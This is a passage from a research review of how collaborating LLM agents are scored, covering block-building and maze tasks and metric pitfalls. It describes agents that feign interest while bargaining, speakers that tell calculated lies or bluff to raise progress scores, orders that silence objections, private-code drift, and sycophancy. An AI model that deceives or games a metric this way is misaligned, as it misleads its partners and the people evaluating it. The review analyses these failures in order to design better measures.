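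The direction of causation is also uncertain. A team that misplaces many blocks will have both low progress and many reasons to remove blocks, even if the removals do no harm. Part of the correlation arises because a turn used to remove a block can't be used to place one. Removing too few blocks can also limit progress. The oracle called for removals on 43% of DeepSeek-Lite's turns, but the Builder attempted them on only 15%, and the team finished with below-average progress.

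Nath and colleagues describe correction spirals as specific to frontier models, where they report a correlation of −0.970 between extra removals and progress. Their p-value of 0.006 fits a sample of five models, not seven. The published figures for all seven give a correlation of about −0.93, which is still very strong but depends heavily on Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o being far ahead of the rest. In the open-weight group, the correlation is −0.535 and not significant, and models that made more use of their unique view made slightly more progress. Yet the example the researchers trace turn by turn comes from Qwen-32B, an open-weight model.

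In that game, a large orange block lay in the middle layer on the left wall. On turns 10, 13 and 14, Directors asked the Builder to remove it from the bottom layer. The simulator rejected the move each time because the orange block was on top of a different block, which was in the bottom layer. No Director corrected the layer, and on turn 14 the Director who could not see that part of the structure endorsed the request.

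The Builder was partly responsible for this. Its prompt required it to work out layers from the board, never trusting the layer a Director named, and to act first on anything that two or more Directors agreed on. It followed only the second rule. It could also have asked a question, but it asked at most one per Director model across all the games. A more capable listener would probably have understood which orange block the Directors meant.

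### Poor judging or too little time?

The simplest explanation for the disagreement is that the judges' scores don't capture what matters. The message judge could not verify whether a message was true, and it may have rewarded Directors for messages that sounded observant but asked for a pointless removal. On this view, the progress score correctly ranks GPT-4.1-mini below Mistral-7B.

Alternatively, the Directors may have been right to ask for corrections, but the game ended before the corrections led to progress. Teams have little time to benefit from a correction because they have fewer turns than the structure has filled positions. They can finish only by using several large blocks and making very few mistakes, and only 16 of the 300 games ended in a complete structure.

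Nath and colleagues answer that the weaker teams attempted extra removals early in the game, before mistakes had built up on the board, so they cannot have been reacting to mistakes. But this answer relies on the oracle, which apparently misses wrong blocks in columns below full height. Suppose the Builder puts a yellow block at the bottom of an empty column where a red one belongs. A sensible Director would ask for its removal at once, while it is still on top. The oracle would instead recommend placing the next block on it, and the Director's request would count as an extra removal.

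This weakness affects the whole analysis because extra removals are the main evidence for correction spirals. It might also explain why the oracle called for many more removals after turn 10, when more columns would have been tall enough for it to check.

On every turn from 10 to 14, the oracle's first recommendation was to put a green block on top of the orange block. Yet Nath and colleagues describe removing the orange block from the middle layer as "the correct prerequisite" that no Director asked for. If they are right, the Directors had correctly noticed that the orange block was misplaced but named the wrong layer, and the oracle's move would have covered the misplaced block. If the orange block belonged in the middle layer, the Directors were wrong about both the block and the layer.

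Neither reading explains everything. The judges have blind spots, but those alone would probably make the correlation weak, not negative. Sound corrections are also unlikely to account for all the removals. A GPT-4.1-mini team tried to remove something on almost half its turns and ended with only 35% of the structure in place. A plausible combination of the two readings is that some Directors noticed real mistakes but described them badly, and their Builders couldn't work out what they meant.

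### The same disagreement in other tasks

Before LLMs became common, researchers had already found that task success and dialogue quality could differ. In the game GuessWhat?!, one player asks yes-or-no questions to find out which object in a picture the other has in mind. In *Beyond Task Success* (2019), Shekhar, Venkatesh and colleagues compared two systems with similar success rates. One had learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for guessing correctly, and its language was much poorer and more repetitive. In *The Interplay of Task Success and Dialogue Quality* (2021), Testoni and Bernardi found that models learned to guess accurately while they were still learning to talk well. Researchers who kept the version with the highest success rate therefore often kept one with a limited vocabulary. These systems are far weaker than current ones, but the studies show that a success score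 can stop improving while the dialogue could still get much better.

Newer work has looked at which features of a conversation go with success. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of LLMs five tasks in which each player had private information. In one, each player saw a position from the same chess game, and they had to decide which position came earlier. Each player had 128 tokens (pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word), split over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. In most tasks, more turns didn't help, and in two tasks about picking out an image, they made results worse, even though players could always spread a two-turn conversation over more turns. The players tended to stop early instead of using the extra turns to check their answer.

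Several plausible measures of good conversation turned out to be poor guides to success:

- **Information density.** The researchers multiplied the share of content words by a measure of how new each turn's words were. Gemma3-12B had the densest chess conversations, with phrases like "strong central pawn structure", but did no better than chance.
- **Coherence.** They scored how smoothly each turn followed from the last. Letting Gemini models reason before speaking improved their chess results but made the conversations less coherent.
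- **Sycophancy.** An LLM judge found uncritical agreement or acceptance of false claims in 16–20% of chess dialogues, with no significant differences between models, although their success rates ranged from about 50% to over 90%.

The results on sycophancy show how style can mislead a judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning, got 91.4% of the eight-turn chess games right, yet 19.6% of its conversations contained an apology. In one game, a player from the same model family apologised for a mistake and then repeated the same statement. The models' handling of each other's suggestions was more reassuring. When one Gemini 2.5 Pro player proposed an answer early and the other accepted it, the answer was right 95.0% of the time. Eisenstein and colleagues still conclude that stylistic sycophancy partly explains poor collaboration, but their analysis does little to support this.

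The density formula explains part of the disagreement, because it gives higher scores to conversations that end early. But a comparison with people also suggests that higher density doesn't mean more success. In a similar image task, people succeeded 86–91% of the time, more often than any of the models. Their conversations, which included many "um"s and "okay"s, had a density of about 25, compared with 40–70 for the models. The comparison is rough, since the people were speaking aloud, had no limit on turns, and had to choose among more images.

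Success rates could be misleading too. In another task, two players each had a list of people and had to find the one person on both lists. Models succeeded more often when they had more turns, mostly because they had more chances to guess. With 16 turns, a program that proposed names at random beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning. A researcher who looked only at success rates might have concluded that the models were making good use of a longer conversation.

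### When a judge's score does track the outcome

In a counterexample from *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), two agents were given the same 6×6 maze with different cells hidden, and had to agree on every move. The main outcome was the share of the shortest route the pair completed. The researchers tested each of 32 models first alone, with both partial maps, and then paired with a copy of itself. Most did much worse in pairs. GPT-4.1-mini could solve mazes alone, but two copies together completed 39% of the route on average and reached the goal in only 1% of games.

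Davidson and colleagues then had LLMs annotate about 2,650 conversations from 53 pairings. The LLMs recorded whether each agent had confirmed the start and goal, shared its map, and tried to merge the two maps. These checks accounted for six of the eight points in a "grounding" score, which measures how far the agents established a common understanding. The other two points depended on how early the agents combined the maps. Across the 53 pairings, the score's correlation with the outcome was 0.69.

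This score may have done better than the judges in the block task for two reasons. First, its questions are about specific acts, such as whether an agent shared its map, rather than whether a message was good, and annotators agreed fairly well on the total, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.79. Second, sharing a map is very close to what the maze requires, since nobody can plan a complete route without information from both maps. The nearest equivalent in the block task would be to ask whether a message names the colour, size, layer and cell of a block that the Builder can place next.

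The correlation does not show that grounding caused the success. Stronger models may share their maps and also plan better routes. The researchers controlled for model strength, which they had assigned themselves, and the association remained. They estimate that a greater tendency to plan more than three moves ahead mediated 38% of it, but warn that one moderately strong unmeasured factor could weaken this result. They also chose the features after reading transcripts, which makes the score more likely to fit these conversations, so a new set of pairings would be a fairer test.

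Another experiment in the same study gives better evidence that agents' early messages matter. When OpenAI's o3 wrote only the first message and GPT-4.1-mini then took over, the pair did substantially better than two copies of GPT-4.1-mini. o3 had seen only half the maze when it wrote that message, so it could not have given away the solution. It typically set out a coordinate system and asked for the missing cells.

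The outcome in this study also depends on a judge. The agents could describe their route however they liked, so GPT-4.1 read each conversation and extracted the moves before a program checked them. When the researchers had two other models repeat the grading, at least one grader disagreed on 29% of the successful paired games and 5% of the failures. GPT-5's apparent failures were errors in extracting its route. Claude Sonnet 4 agents sometimes explored separately, which the instructions arguably allowed but the program couldn't score.

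### Confident teams and cooperative teams

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded both the outcomes and the process of collaboration in *CollabSim*. They adapted four classic experiments on human teams for LLM agents and compared ordinary agents with agents given advice based on theories of collaboration. After every action, each agent also reported how confident it was that it understood the shared task.

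In a version of the Map Task with short messages, ordinary Llama-4 agents reported a confidence of 0.99 but reproduced the route with an accuracy of 0.04. The confidence was self-reported rather than rated by a judge, but the gap is a reason to be wary of asking agents whether they have understood each other.

Measures of the agents' behavior also sometimes disagreed with the outcome. In one task, three agents had to pool separate facts to choose the best candidate. The advice raised the rate at which Qwen3.6 agents mentioned the key candidate from 0.09 to 0.16, but the share who voted correctly fell from 67% to 0%. In an investment game, Claude 4.6 agents given the advice put 83% of their investments into the shared fund in groups of three and 64% in groups of nine. Their average wealth was still higher in groups of nine (15,005, compared with 5,143), probably because a larger group can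 build up a larger fund.

The Map Task is also relevant to correction spirals, because many corrections there accompanied an almost perfect result. When the guide could see what the follower was drawing, GPT-5.5 pairs raised their accuracy from 0.52 to 0.98. They also sent 33 messages instead of 12, and corrections rose from none to 36% of the follower's drawing actions. The conversation became less efficient by the researchers' measure, progress per message. The difference from the block task may be that the guide could see each mistake as it happened and had time to get it fixed.

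These figures are suggestive at best, because the tables contain no standard errors and the voting results appear to come from a single group of three agents in each condition. In a fourth task, where agents trade shapes, the average wealth of ordinary Llama-4 and Qwen3.6 agents is identical in all five conditions, which is almost certainly a copying error. Chen and colleagues show that outcome and process can diverge in many ways, but the study is too small to establish how often they do.

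### An experiment that could settle it

To choose between the two readings of the block-task results, a researcher would need to have people rate a set of dialogues, and also extend and rerun those same games. If the ratings came from one set of games and the reruns from another, any difference in results might come from the games themselves. Much of the material already exists, because Nath and colleagues saved their game logs and have replayed them to classify errors.

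The human raters should see the three target views, the board and the conversation up to the messages they are rating. They should not see the model's name, the oracle moves, the Builder's reply or the final score. For each request to remove a block, they would say whether the request made sense and whether a careful Builder could tell which block the Director meant. An LLM judge should answer the same questions from the same information. A program can check, without raters, whether each block that a Director wanted removed matches the block in the target.

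The researcher would then restore the game to the moment before a removal request and continue it in three ways: with the original message, with the request corrected to name the right layer, and with an instruction from the same Director to place a block instead. Each version should run to turn 20 and then to turn 60. The simulator currently shortens the conversation history once it passes 50 messages, so the longer games would need a higher limit. Otherwise the agents might repeat mistakes because they could no longer read about them. Detecting the effect of a single message takes many reruns, so it would be sensible to sample requests from many games and average their effects.

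| Result | If the judges miss what matters | If 20 turns are too few for sound corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Blind human ratings of messages the LLM judge liked | Low | High |
| Blocks that Directors wanted removed | Mostly correct | Mostly wrong |
| Progress by turn 60 | Still behind the other teams | Level with them or ahead |
| Asking for a placement instead of a removal | Better at turns 20 and 60 | Better at turn 20, worse at turn 60 |

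The results might not fit either column. If people rated the requests highly and the blocks really were wrong, but the teams were still behind at turn 60, the Builder would be the most likely cause. Repeating the reruns with a stronger Builder would test that. If correcting the layer alone rescued most of the games, the Directors' main fault would be a breach of Quality in a single detail, which neither the message judge nor the final score can identify. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) suggests an easier way to start. In its version of the maze task, the two agents have to agree only on the next move, so a researcher could compare human ratings of a short exchange with the one decision it was meant to produce.

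## What a progress score undercounts and what it wrongly rewards

A progress score can undercount cooperative talk, such as a question that changes nothing on the board, and wrongly reward uncooperative talk, such as a false statement that happens to produce the right move. Both errors matter more when researchers train agents to raise the score, because the agents then have an incentive to ask fewer questions and mislead more.

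### Thirty seconds of talk before one move

VanderHoeven and colleagues analyse a stretch of the human recordings in which a group talks for 29.6 seconds before the Builder removes a small red block. They label each of the 23 turns by function. Only one is an instruction ("stick that on top of the blue"). Five are clarifying questions from the Builder, and most of the others are confirmations, corrections or guesses about which block someone means.

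The group disagrees about the colours of the blocks. One Director says that a block the others call yellow "is showing green", and the Builder can't see any yellow at all. They sort this out by pointing at one block after another and checking what each person calls it.

The board doesn't change during this exchange, so the talk adds nothing to the progress score. The removal that follows can't raise completion either, since the Builder is only clearing the way to the block underneath.

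Objections are especially easy to undervalue. In one exchange, the Builder points to a spot and asks "Right here?", and the Director answers "No, no, no, no." If this stops the Builder from putting a block in the wrong place, it saves two moves, one to place the block and one to remove it. The objection earns no credit in the score, because preventing a mistake doesn't change the board.

The simulator penalizes questions more than the human task does. Five clarifying questions would use a quarter of a 20-turn game. VanderHoeven and colleagues also count requests for clarification as failed moves in their failure rates, so a Builder's sensible question counts the same as an attempt to place a block in mid-air.

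The excerpt shows that useful talk can score zero, but not how often it does. VanderHoeven and colleagues selected and edited it to illustrate repair, and nobody can tell from a transcript which of the 23 turns the group needed. The excerpt begins nine and a half minutes into the recording, and the whole task usually takes about seven minutes, so this group may have been more confused than most.

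### When repetition helps

Grice's maxim of Quantity seems to rule out telling people what they already know. Before the work on PARADISE, Walker's *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning* examined how closely people follow this rule in 55 conversations from a radio programme where callers asked for financial advice. Walker classed about 12% of utterances as redundant, meaning that their content had already been said or followed from something already said.

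They seemed to serve three purposes. Some showed that the speaker had heard and accepted something, as when the host said that a caller could move money "without penalty" and the caller repeated "Without penalty." Others spelled out a conclusion. Just after learning who was eligible for a certain account, one caller mentioned having a company pension, and the host added that the caller was therefore not eligible. The rest brought a fact back to mind. After 14 utterances on another subject, the host reminded a caller that all their certificates were for six months, and then advised against putting all one's eggs in one basket.

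Counting such utterances doesn't show that they helped, so Walker built a simulation called Design-World. Two artificial agents choose four pieces of furniture for each room of a two-room house. Each agent starts with 12 pieces, each worth between 10 and 56 points, and both agents know all the values. They take turns proposing pieces. An agent that can think of a better option rejects the proposal and suggests that option instead.

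The agents have limited memories. Each agent stores a fact at a point in a three-dimensional space, takes a short random step and stores the next fact there. To recall something, it searches outwards from its current position, but only up to a fixed distance, so it more easily finds facts that are recent or that it has stored several times. Walker compared agents with short, medium and long search distances.

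The measure of performance was:

performance = quality of the solution − collaborative effort

collaborative effort = (c₁ × messages) + (c₂ × inferences) + (c₃ × memory retrievals)

The counts cover both agents over the whole conversation, and the researcher chooses the penalties c₁, c₂ and c₃. If each message lowers the score by 10 points, adding a reminder to each of eight proposals lowers it by 80. One finished house in the paper is worth 434 points, so to make up for that, the reminders would have to raise the house's value by almost a fifth or save 80 points' worth of effort elsewhere.

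Walker ran 200 conversations for each combination of strategy and memory, and compared agents that added reminders with agents that only made proposals. In the table, "same" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Task | Reminder | Main cost | Low memory | Medium memory | High memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost only their own points | What the proposed piece is worth | None | Same | Same | Same |
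| | | Retrievals | Same | Better | Same |
| | | Messages | Worse | Same | Worse |
| | That a piece has been used | None | Worse | Same | Better |
| One mistake ruins the whole plan | That a piece has been used | None | Same | Better | Better |
| Agents must choose a piece for the same reason | What the proposed piece is worth | None | Better | Better | Better |
| | | Messages | Better | Better | Worse |
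| Agents must both notice matching colours in one room | An earlier choice that matches | None | Better | Same | Same |
| Agents must both notice matching colours across rooms | An earlier choice that matches | None | Better | Better | Better |
| | | Messages | Better | Better | Better |

Reminders helped most when both agents had to draw the same conclusion or when mistakes had serious consequences. Agents with poor memories did not necessarily benefit most, because in the easiest task a reminder could push more useful facts out of reach, such as what other furniture was available. Agents with good memories could still retrieve outdated beliefs, such as that they had a rug they had already used. Two such agents could also each think of several colour matches and settle on different ones. A reminder helped with both problems.

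These results depend on Walker's model of memory and on the penalties Walker chose. The agents were also unrealistically rigid, because any agent that gave reminders gave them every time. People can save reminders for when a partner seems to have forgotten something, so the simulation may underestimate how useful repetition is.

The results still count against treating redundancy as a breach. In VanderHoeven and colleagues' proof, an utterance breaches Relation if everything in it is already true of the board. A Director who says only "The left corner is full now" therefore breaches Relation, even though the remark could stop the Builder from wasting a turn on a fourth block. The remark is much like telling a partner in Design-World that the green rug has gone.

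### Slowing a group down on purpose

A group can also move too fast. In the Wason card task, people see four cards, such as D, A, 4 and 7, and must decide which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7. Many people choose the 4, which can't disprove the rule whatever is on its back. If everyone in a group quickly agrees on A and 4, the most helpful contribution might be to ask what they could learn from turning over the 4.

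In *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to make contributions of this kind, which they call friction. Under their method, FAAF, when participants hold contradictory beliefs about something that matters to the task, the model should prompt them to look at the evidence again without giving them the answer. In 500 recorded group chats about the card task, people did this 3.46 times per group on average. Such utterances make up about a tenth of the 17,110 in the collection, though Nath and colleagues call them sparse.

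To get more examples, the researchers had GPT-4o read dialogues, describe the conflicting beliefs, write possible interventions and score them from 1 to 10. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of better and worse interventions, using this loss:

loss = [1 − β(ΔR + ΔR′)]²

ΔR is how much training has strengthened the model's preference for the better intervention when it sees both the dialogue and the description of the disagreement. ΔR′ is the same quantity when it sees only the dialogue. Training pushes their sum towards 1/β. The aim is to teach the model which disagreements matter as well as how to respond to them.

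GPT-4o then compared the FAAF model's interventions with those of a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. It preferred FAAF's in 75.7% of cases in the card task, compared with 70.8% for a model trained with DPO. In a task where three people work out the weights of blocks, the figures were 91.5% and 82.9% on simulated dialogues. On transcripts of real groups they were 90.9% and 89.0%, a difference smaller than the margin of error. GPT-4o had also written and scored the training examples, and it judged only single interventions, so these results don't show that any group did better.

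A follow-up paper, *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025), measured what groups achieved. Copies of GPT-4o-mini played the participants in 50 dialogues of ten turns, and an intervention agent spoke on every turn. In a second condition, the researchers told the participants to acknowledge the interventions but not act on them. The table gives the results for the card task. "Agreement" is the average share of possible task-related statements that the group agreed on.

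| Training of the intervention agent | Correct | Agreement | Correct, advice ignored | Agreement, advice ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAAF | 48.5% | 20.1% | 52.6% | 19.6% |
| DPO | 41.8% | 20.9% | 42.8% | 20.1% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 40.9% | 18.0% | 38.2% | 18.1% |
| Imitation of selected dialogues | 36.9% | 21.0% | 47.4% | 17.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.5% | 20.4% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
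| IPO | 35.2% | 20.5% | 39.1% | 19.2% |

In the normal condition, the groups that agreed on the most statements were among the less accurate. A researcher who treated each agreed statement as a milestone would have ranked imitation first and FAAF fifth. Similarly, in the weights task, groups advised by the DPO model agreed on more statements than groups advised by the FAAF model (5.7 against 5.1), but on average 16.6% of their shared statements were wrong, compared with 7.1% for the FAAF groups.

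FAAF's lead in accuracy, 48.5% to 41.8%, is less certain than the published standard errors suggest. Those errors are about one percentage point, which would require roughly 2,500 independent results. Fifty dialogues provide about that many only if every participant is counted separately on every turn, and those results are far from independent. With one final answer per dialogue, the standard error would be about seven points, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

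It is also odd that groups with the FAAF agent did better when they were supposed to ignore it. Nath and colleagues think later interventions made up for earlier ones that participants had disregarded. But advice that has no effect can't improve an answer, so either participants absorbed some of it or the instruction to ignore it changed their behaviour in another way. A condition with no interventions would help to separate these explanations.

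Nath and colleagues warn that too much friction could halt a collaboration, and suggest limiting how often the agent speaks or letting it intervene only when the task is at risk. A progress score would be useful here because it would at least show when a group had stopped making progress.

### Falsehoods and bluffs that help

A speaker who can predict a listener's mistakes can choose a false statement because it will lead the listener to the correct move. The speakers simulated by Sumers and colleagues did this systematically, exaggerating the value of a shape to make the listener pick the right object. VanderHoeven and colleagues' claim that any correct move following an instruction with no valid target is "purely coincidental" is therefore too strong.

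A simplified version of their game shows the conflict. Suppose a listener can choose a circle worth 1 point or either of two other objects worth 0. It expects 0 points from any colour or shape it hasn't heard about and, like the simulated listeners, chooses each object with a probability proportional to e^(3 × expected points).

| What the speaker says | Chance of taking the circle | Average points if the circle is worth 1 | Average points if the circle is blue and worth −1 |
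|---|---|---|---|
| "Circles are worth 1" (true) | 90.9% | 0.909 | −0.909 |
| "Circles are worth 2" (false) | 99.5% | 0.995 | −0.995 |

The false statement gains 0.086 points on the first choice, but the false belief it creates loses 0.086 points if the listener later has to choose between a blue circle and two worthless objects. Scoring only the first choice therefore rewards the lie, while scoring both gives the lie and the truth the same score.

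The 2023 model from Sumers and colleagues assigns separate values to the accuracy of the listener's beliefs and the quality of its actions. In the example, a speaker tells the truth if honesty is worth more than 0.086 points to them. If each point mattered ten times as much to the speaker, that threshold would be 0.86. Scoring a speaker by progress alone sets the value of honesty to zero, but people don't seem to talk that way, since participants in the 2023 experiments gave weight to both the listener's beliefs and its actions.

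Bluffing is probably a more common problem than calculated lying. Suppose a Director can see only the end of a block and confidently says it is small. If the guess is right, the Builder places the block at once. If it is wrong, the team loses one turn placing the block and another removing it. An honest Director would say "I can't tell, ask the others", which takes one turn.

Suppose an honest answer from the Director uses one turn without adding a block, and a wrong bluff uses two. If all the remaining turns add a correct block, a team with an honest Director has T − 1 blocks after T turns. A team with a bluffing Director has T blocks if the bluff was right and T − 2 if it was wrong. The averages are equal when bluffs are right half the time. When they are right 60% of the time, bluffing is ahead by 0.2 blocks on average, however long the game lasts. This assumes that the team notices a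 mistake immediately. Bluffing does worse if other blocks cover the mistake first.

### Orders and shared tricks

An order that cuts off discussion can also raise the score. Suppose a large red block should sit at the bottom of the left corner and run along the far wall, but the Builder has put a small red block there. This looks right to the Director on the left, who would see only the large block's end. The Director who sees the far wall is about to object when the left Director says, "Green on top of the red, and no more discussion."

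The green block belongs in that position, so completion rises by one position in 21, or 4.8 percentage points. Listening to the objection would have led to a removal and no gain on that turn. But the corner now takes five moves instead of three, counting the placement of the green block, because the Builder must remove that block to reach the red one. If the game ends before the repair, a Director who silenced a better-informed partner scores higher than one who listened.

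Agents could also make progress without sharing any knowledge. Suppose the Builder has the exploration tool, the next block is small and the Builder knows where it goes. If three Directors ignored their views and each guessed a different colour, one of them would be right 60% of the time, because there are five colours. The Builder could then use the tool to find the right colour, so the information would come from the program that checks the structure.

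There is no evidence that any team did this deliberately, but it would be a natural strategy for agents to learn if they trained with the tool and earned rewards only for progress.

### Progress as a training target

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975 while discussing British monetary policy. A popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

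Some of this happens even if nobody exploits the measure. Suppose a team's score is the sum of its cooperativity and its luck, and that the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Teams that score 10 points above the mean are then, on average, only 5 points above the mean in cooperativity, so picking the highest scorers yields half the improvement one might expect from their scores. Training can widen the gap, because agents may discover falsehoods and tricks that were previously too rare to matter.

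Agents rewarded only for success can stop using words in their ordinary sense, a problem called language drift. If a Director always says "red" to mean green and the Builder has learned to place a green block, every move is correct and the progress score is perfect. But a new Builder who spoke ordinary English would get every such block wrong.

In 2017, Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained neural network agents to bargain over books, hats and balls, first on human conversations and then by rewarding them for good deals. When they updated both agents during the second stage, the language moved away from human English, so they kept one agent fixed. Some agents also learned to feign interest in an item they didn't want so they could concede it later.

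In 2019, Lee, Cho and Kiela studied two agents, one that translated French into English and another that translated the English into German. Both earned rewards for good German. The German improved while the English became a worse translation of the French. Rewarding fluent English kept the sentences grammatical, but the researchers got the best results when they also tied the English to pictures of what it described.

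These systems were much weaker than today's models, which start with a far better command of language. But outcome rewards can still make an LLM's text harder to read. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, a model it had trained with rewards for correct answers and for following a simple format, mixed languages in its reasoning and was often hard to follow. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance. R1-Zero's reasoning wasn't addressed to a partner, so this isn't quite the same problem, but it shows that a model can answer correctly and still be hard to understand.

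The Directors that VanderHoeven and colleagues trained had less opportunity to drift because they learned from a fixed set of written instructions instead of inventing new ones through play. Rewarding them directly for progress would remove that protection.

### Which remedies help

Scoring over a longer horizon credits questions, repairs and objections that help later. Longer horizons made Sumers and colleagues' speakers both more useful and more honest. When the speakers planned for all nine objects, the average result over all possible choices rose to 0.75 points for the speaker whose goal was to get the best object chosen and 0.95 for the one that maximised expected points. Both results were well above the purely truthful speaker's.

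The speaker's goal mattered as well as the horizon. When both speakers always sent the best message for their goal, the speaker that maximised expected points was fully truthful, and its listener averaged 1.28 points. The speaker whose goal was to get the best object chosen was truthful only half the time, and its listener averaged 0.96. For this speaker, a true message about green and a false one about circles were equally good, since either made the listener likely to choose the green circle. Rewarding one milestone in the block task could have the same weakness.

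A longer horizon still leaves the bluffing Director's advantage unchanged, and makes the effect of a single message harder to detect. Forward-simulated rewards, such as those used to train CollabLLM, also depend on simulated partners behaving like real ones.

**Effort terms** discourage padding, but they have to include the listener's effort. With three Director messages per turn, a reminder that prevents one misplaced block saves two turns, or six messages. A penalty on the speaker's words alone would treat the reminder as waste. Walker's formula handles this better, but the same reminder can help or hurt the score depending on how each kind of effort is weighted, so researchers should report results for several sets of weights. Effort terms could also make language drift worse, because a private code is often shorter than plain English.

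Truth constraints directly target false statements that help the task. A program could extract the colour, size and position from each message and reject any message that doesn't match the Director's view. This would also catch a Director who says "red" for green. Subtracting points for false statements is weaker, because a lie still raises the score if it gains more points than the penalty removes.

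However, a check for false statements about the blocks would miss an order to stop talking or an instruction that leaves out the layer. It would also miss some bluffs. If the program accepted any size that matched the Director's view, "It's small" would pass even when the Director could see only the end of a large block. A better check would test whether the Director had enough evidence to say it. If an LLM has to make that judgement, agents may learn to write messages that satisfy the LLM.

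The best test for private codes is to pair an agent with an unfamiliar partner. Suppose a trained Director does 12 points better than an untrained one when both work with the Builder from training, but only 2 points better when both work with a new Builder. About 10 points of the improvement then depend on the familiar partner. Not all of this dependence is bad, since people who work together also develop useful shorthand, but a Director that will work with strangers must be able to work without it.

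An agent that works with different partners also has more reason to be explicit. In a follow-up paper, Nath and colleagues prove that agents trained with methods such as DPO and IPO are optimal only if others carry out their suggestions unchanged. In their example, an agent suggests turning over an odd-numbered card but doesn't say to leave the even-numbered one alone, and its partner turns over both. Suppose the short version works with 60% of partners, and adding "but leave the 4" raises this to 90%. An agent that trains only with a partner who understands the short version still has no reason to add those words.

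The FAAF agent met little of this variety. It learned from dialogues in which GPT-4o played the participants, and the researchers tested it with GPT-4o-mini, a closely related model. Even varied Builders would fail to expose the Director who shuts down discussion if they all followed orders. At least some partners should be willing to say that another Director hasn't spoken yet.
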